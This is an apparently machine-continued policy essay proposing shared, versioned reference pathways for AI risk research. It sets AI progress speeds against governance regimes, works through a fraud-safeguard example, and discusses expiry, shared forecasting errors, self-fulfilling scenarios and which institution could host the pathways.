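| Unattended use, December 2028 | Supervision | Current Rules | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (2.25 units of use) | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Middle (4 units) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Fast (9 units) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |

The Fast path under Supervision has less unattended AI use than the Middle path under Current Rules, so a researcher who knew only the speed of progress could wrongly expect the Fast path to have more.

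A half-page narrative would explain each cell. For Fast with Supervision, it might describe AI that could run a company's accounts alone, a law that requires a clerk's approval for large payments, and managers who press the clerk to approve them in bulk. The data file would have one row for each cell in each quarter, 72 in total, with a unit and a source for every column.

The first release would be version 1.0, dated January 2027 and valid until the end of that year. A corrected starting value would make it 1.1, and new paths would make it 2.0. Researchers could still use an expired version to reproduce an old result, but not to start a new study. The designers would check the paths every quarter and withdraw parts of the set early after certain events:

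- A public system passes 170 hours, the Slow path's value for December 2028. The Slow path is then obsolete.
- Task length at the end of 2027 is still below 145 hours. The Fast path is then too fast.
- The United States, the European Union or China changes its law on what AI may do without approval. Current Rules then needs a new version.
- A journal retracts a study behind one of the numbers, or AI systems take over more than half of AI research. The designers then review the whole set.

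If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 170 hours around July 2027, six months after release. The designers would then need to replace the Slow path almost from the start.

Sarma and colleagues suggest the last trigger as a reason to revise assumptions about slow progress. They also warn against tripwires that change policy automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their meaning when AI crosses them. An automatic rule is easier to defend here because withdrawing a data file is a much smaller step than changing a law.

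### Which differences matter to risk

Designers should include an axis only if changing its value changes the results of risk studies. They could test this before release by running several risk models with a high and a low value for each candidate axis, then dropping the axes that barely change the results.

The pathways would need to describe more than AI capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as measures of risk, and notes that analyses based on them often miss how attackers behave and how harm occurs. In studies of fraud or software failures, what AI is allowed to do without approval is more directly related to the harm than capability is.

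Governance can also change which risks are large. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates several strategies on four core risks. It rates one strategy, building an "off switch" and halting AI development, as low on three risks and mid on the fourth. It rates another, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, as high on one risk, mid on two and low on one. The three packages above form a single scale from loose to strict, which suits a study of fraud but would be little use for a study of war.

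They also leave out access to models. For research on AI-assisted bioweapons, whether anyone can download a capable model may matter most. Adding access as a third axis with three levels would make 27 cells, and few teams would run them all. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that people can reason through a strategy directly when there are only a few scenarios, but need more complicated methods when there are many. An optional column for access would probably be better than a third axis. Teams that can't run all nine cells could run the Middle path with Supervision and with Rollback, since these two cells differ in only one respect.

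### The fraud example on two cells

Suppose that fraud depends on unattended use. As in the earlier example, safeguard X leaves 20 billion dollars of fraud per unit, while safeguard Y leaves a fixed 12 billion plus another 12 billion per unit.

| Middle path, December 2028 | Supervision | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended use | 0.4 units | 2.0 units |
| Fraud left with safeguard X | 8 billion | 40 billion |
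| Fraud left with safeguard Y | 16.8 billion | 36 billion |

Safeguard X is better under the Supervision rules and safeguard Y is better under the Rollback rules, even though AI is equally capable and equally used in both cells. The choice of safeguard also matters less than the choice of rules. Under Rollback, switching from X to Y saves $4 billion, while keeping X and moving to Supervision saves $32 billion.

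That saving of 32 billion comes partly from assuming that Supervision keeps the unattended share at 10 percent and that approval stops fraud. If clerks approve everything, most of the saving disappears. A team that wants to measure what supervision achieves would have to model how clerks decide what to approve.

X is the better choice in six of the nine cells, but this doesn't mean it has a two-in-three chance of being the better choice, because the cells have no probabilities. The designers could also change the count by adding another fast path.

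### What researchers would gain

Both fraud teams could publish results for the same nine cases, so readers would not have to work out which team had assumed more AI. The models would still differ, as they did in climate research.

Shared pathways would save small groups work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) needed several futures for world economic growth and assembled them from an essay, a Goldman Sachs study and economists' papers. Growth reaches 30 percent a year from 2028 in one scenario, while in another AI adds 7 percent to output over ten years, or about 0.7 percent a year. The paper also had to line up the scenarios' starting points by keeping growth at its historical trend until the end of 2025.

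*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also starts from its own set of futures. In one, AI remains a tool and people still earn a share of income from their thinking, while in another that share falls to zero and owners of capital receive all of it. To use the two papers together, a researcher would have to convert one set of futures into the other.

This convenience may lead researchers to borrow a scenario without ever examining it, as happened with RCP8.5. A team that builds its own scenarios at least learns which assumptions it is making. Requiring users to run at least two cells would help.

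Shared pathways would also help reviewers. Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, draw on the climate experience to argue that a shared, science-based understanding is an important first step towards collective action. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls the yearly assessment planned for the United Nations "monumental", and mentions a database that had grown to 1,600 AI risks. A pathway can't help with such a list, because descriptions of risks contain no numbers to recalculate. It would help with quantified studies, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds that most published estimates still measure AI's capabilities rather than the harm it might cause.

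A grid would also show where research is missing. If forty studies covered the Middle path under Current Rules and none covered the Fast path under Supervision, funders could see the gap. But they would not see gaps outside the grid. Climate researchers could fill every cell of the scenario matrix without noticing that the SSPs included almost nothing about AI.

### Paths that expire, and sudden jumps

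A journal article can easily take a year from first draft to publication. In that time, task length would double on the Slow path and grow tenfold on the Fast path, so many studies would appear after their pathway had expired. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that in a field moving this fast, any snapshot "requires a commitment to revision".

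Teams could answer much of this objection by publishing their code, so that anyone could run it on the newest data file. That works for computer models but not for an experiment with 500 volunteers. Researchers can also state results in a form that doesn't expire. In the fraud example, Y overtakes X at 1.5 units of unattended use, whatever year the world reaches that level. The pathway then shows how soon that might happen and under which rules. Expiry therefore seems a more serious problem for studies that report a single figure for a single year than for other studies.

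Sudden jumps are harder to represent because the paths are smooth curves. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute about what happens once AI reaches human level at important tasks. Some researchers expect continuous progress that everyone can observe. Others expect AI to automate AI research and compress years of progress into months, possibly inside a company before the public sees a new product. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to keep progress slow.

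Designers could add a version in which task length rises tenfold in a single quarter, and ask teams to report their results with and without it. The COVID-19 modellers made a similar allowance for an unknown variant of the virus. The factor of ten would be arbitrary, but comparing the results would still show which safeguards fail when there is no time to adapt. It would not show how likely such a jump is.

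### Keeping policy apart from the trajectory

Climate researchers can leave climate policy out of the SSPs and add it later, partly because a carbon tax hardly affects birth rates, but an AI law can change almost every variable in an AI pathway. A treaty that caps training runs slows the growth of compute by definition, and chip controls shift compute between countries. Even a rule about approving payments may reduce the sales revenue that funds the next training run.

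The illustrative design deals with this by putting rules about using AI in the packages and rules about training it in the path. A researcher studying a treaty on training would compare the Fast and Slow paths under the same package. That comparison is rough because the remaining risks depend on why progress slowed, so a careful study would need its own variant.

Rules about use would also affect the path over time. Suppose Supervision cost developers a quarter of their revenue, and their largest training run grew threefold each year instead of fourfold. After two years it would be 9 times as large as in 2026, rather than 16 times. That difference is large, but much smaller than the gap between the Slow path (4 times) and the Fast path (36 times). Treating the rules and the path as separate therefore looks tolerable over two years, but probably wouldn't over ten.

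Whether a study can describe its futures separately from policy depends on its question. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* first describes its futures without any policy. That is reasonable for a study of who should receive the income from AI, as long as redistribution doesn't much affect how fast AI develops, but it would not work for a study of whether to build the technology at all.

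### No agreed unit, and errors that everyone shares

Some AI researchers doubt that capability can be measured on a single scale. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields. It could be close to matching them in the rest or very far from it, depending on which fields those are. They recommend tracking several kinds of ability, and a data file could easily have a column for each.

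Researchers would disagree about the values in even one column. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks, and METR's newer estimate is already outside that range. With a version number, readers would know which rate a study had used, though the disagreement over which rate is right would remain.

A greater danger is that everyone uses the same wrong number. If ten teams make independent mistakes about AI progress, some will guess too high and others too low, so averaging their results cancels part of the error. If all ten use one pathway, they share its error, and averaging does not reduce it. In practice, the teams' mistakes would not be independent even without a shared pathway. Many figures in published scenario sets already come from Epoch AI and METR, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social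 networks and incentives, which can make their errors alike.

Experts have made this kind of shared mistake before. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI would score on standard tests. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records underestimated progress, and the results fell at the far upper end of what they thought possible. A set of pathways built from those forecasts would have been too slow throughout, and every study that used it would have repeated the error.

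Designers can reduce this risk by making the outer paths more extreme than most experts expect and by taking the Fast and Slow paths from different sources. They can also invite one team to argue in print that the whole range is wrong. A shared error would at least be easier to trace, as the central banks found after a journal retracted the study behind their damage estimates. But tracing an error doesn't undo decisions already based on it, so the width of the range deserves more of the designers' time than the exact position of the Middle path.

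### When a scenario becomes a target

Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip grows at a steady rate. Sarma and colleagues recount that the American chip industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research to keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to that rate would fall behind.

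An AI pathway could work the same way. A defence ministry might read that AI could handle 490-hour tasks by the end of 2027, assume that a rival country will get there, and pay its own companies to get there first. The extra spending would then help make the Fast path come true. The Slow path could instead persuade officials that they have plenty of time. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how stories about AI risk constrain what governments do, drawing on earlier arguments that shared visions of the future shape funding and regulation.

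The best answer to this objection is that governments already hear predictions of very fast progress from AI companies and independent forecasters. Another data file that includes a slow path and a supervised version of the fast one might even calm them. That effect is plausible for a file that only modellers read, but less so for a pathway backed by the UN, because official backing can lead people to expect what was presented only as a possibility. The chip industry's roadmap was so influential because chipmakers had adopted it as their own plan. AI risk researchers should therefore be wary of asking AI companies to endorse the paths.

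Some influence on policy would be welcome. If the Rollback results alarmed governments enough to keep their rules, the Rollback cells would prove wrong, but publishing them would have done some good.

Designers could leave out figures that show which country or company is ahead. They could also test the pathways' effect on officials before release. One group would see the full set, another only the Fast path and a third nothing, and all three would then be asked how much their country should spend to speed up AI. The trial would be cheap and more useful than further argument about Moore's law.

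### What only companies know

Some columns would depend on data that only AI companies hold, and outsiders can't always take what the companies release at face value. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's result. In the other case, the version of a model that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version people could download.

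The design uses outside measurements of task length, which avoids this problem for public systems but not for internal ones.

The most important column in the fraud example is the unattended share, and nobody publishes it. AI companies have some of the data in their logs, but their customers have some too. A bank knows which payments it lets an AI system make, and a national statistics office could ask a few thousand firms about this every quarter. Pathway designers may therefore depend less on AI companies for data than they fear, at least for risks that arise where people use AI.

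Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, also point to the information gap between policymakers and industry, but describe a different response, in which governments worry less about predicting probabilities and do more to reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and stay able to adapt. This is sensible advice, and much of it requires no pathway. But a government with a limited budget still has to choose between, say, better backups for hospitals and more fraud investigators. To compare them, it needs a description of what might go wrong, which a severe cell could provide even without a probability.

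### Cheaper ways to get part of the benefit

Researchers could get some of the same benefits without agreeing on any future. The costs below are rough guesses.

| Option | What readers of the two fraud studies would gain | What would remain unsolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting template | They would see that team B assumed four times as much AI use | Neither team has run the other's assumption | A few months of work |
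| Crosswalk between existing sets | They could translate one team's "slow" into the other's | The table needs revising whenever a set changes | A few months, then regular updates |
| Public database | They could find other studies with similar assumptions | Many entries would be incomplete | One or two permanent staff |
| Common conditional questions | They would know what experts expect at each level of AI use | Experts give opinions without a model | Little, if an existing panel asks them |
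| Reference pathways | They would see both safeguards at the same levels of use | The models would still differ | About a million dollars a year |

Authors could fill in a one-page template stating the compute, task length, AI use, unattended share and rules they assumed for each year, and whether they meant public or internal systems. Journals and funders could start requiring it within a month. Sarma and colleagues similarly want a single resource that documents the assumptions behind each forecasting model.

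A crosswalk would prevent some misreadings, because one researcher's "slow" scenario can involve faster growth than another's "extreme" one. Sarma and colleagues explain that the researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. In the scenario that Korinek and his co-authors call "extreme", growth in 2030 is 15.4 percent.

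*ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) used the IPCC's database of 3,131 climate scenarios to train machine-learning models that imitate integrated assessment models. This would have been far harder if the teams that produced the scenarios had not shared them. But more than half of the database's variables appear in fewer than a tenth of its scenarios. To avoid such gaps, an AI database would need a short list of compulsory fields, which the template could supply.

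Shared questions would need even less organisation. Sarma and colleagues recommend standard wording and conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change if governments invested more or signed an agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel could add a conditional question about fraud at 0.4 and at 2.0 units of unattended use.

The template should come first, because the database, the crosswalk and the pathways all need the same definitions. But only having both teams run the same pathways would show what each would have found under the other's assumptions.

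### Who could run it, and for how much

The million-dollar estimate is based on three full-time staff and ten modellers each working one day a week, or the equivalent of five full-time people at about 200,000 dollars each. It doesn't include the research teams that would run their own models on the paths, which would probably cost more than developing the paths. The SSPs took far more people and eleven years, but they covered every country and a whole century.

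| Host | Independence | Speed | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Answers to its member governments, which don't include China | Published its scenarios four months after their latest evidence | Steady, from members |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts nominated by many governments advise its chair | Updates between yearly editions | Relies heavily on Britain |
| UN scientific panel | Needs no UN approval for its findings, but faces questions about industry ties | Yearly report and shorter briefs | Partly donors |
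| National AI institutes | Separate from companies but not from their own governments | Fast, with early access to some new systems | National budgets |
| Research consortium | High, if it has several funders | A new set within weeks or months | Fragile |

The OECD has the most relevant experience, since it has published both scenarios and capability indicators. It also runs the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, through which developers report how they manage risks, so it has a way to request data from them.

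The UN panel has the widest membership, with 40 experts from all regions. It produced its first report within five months of their appointment, while the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each assessment. But according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's task is to synthesise existing research, and it covers only non-military AI. It could adopt pathways that others had made, but creating its own would stretch its mandate, which would not cover an arms race.

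The panel's independence is also in dispute. Its findings need no UN approval, and members must disclose their interests. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. People who dislike a pathway could easily cite these ties as a reason to reject it, even though they don't prove that the panel's findings are biased.

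The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The members gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no particular policy. That neutrality would suit a pathway set. According to a press release from the chair's office, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute. A change of government in London could therefore end the arrangement. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, told UN News (2026) that he would like more governments to understand the scenarios for AI's development, so he may well be sympathetic. But he also co-chairs the UN panel, so a pathway endorsed by both bodies would have less independent support than it seemed to.

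National institutes are best placed to supply measurements because some of them test new systems before release. But if each institute published its own pathways, British and American studies would again assume different futures.

A research consortium seems best placed to build the pathways. The COVID-19 modellers showed that a small coordinating group can agree on scenarios within weeks, and a consortium would not need ministers to approve pathways in which their own policies fail. Funding is the weak point, as it still is for the SSPs. A set of AI pathways that missed two updates would be worse than none, because researchers would keep using it after it was out of date. A consortium should therefore secure three years of funding before its first release, with no AI company among the main funders. It should also arrange for an established body such as the OECD to archive the files and mark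 them as expired if the money runs out.
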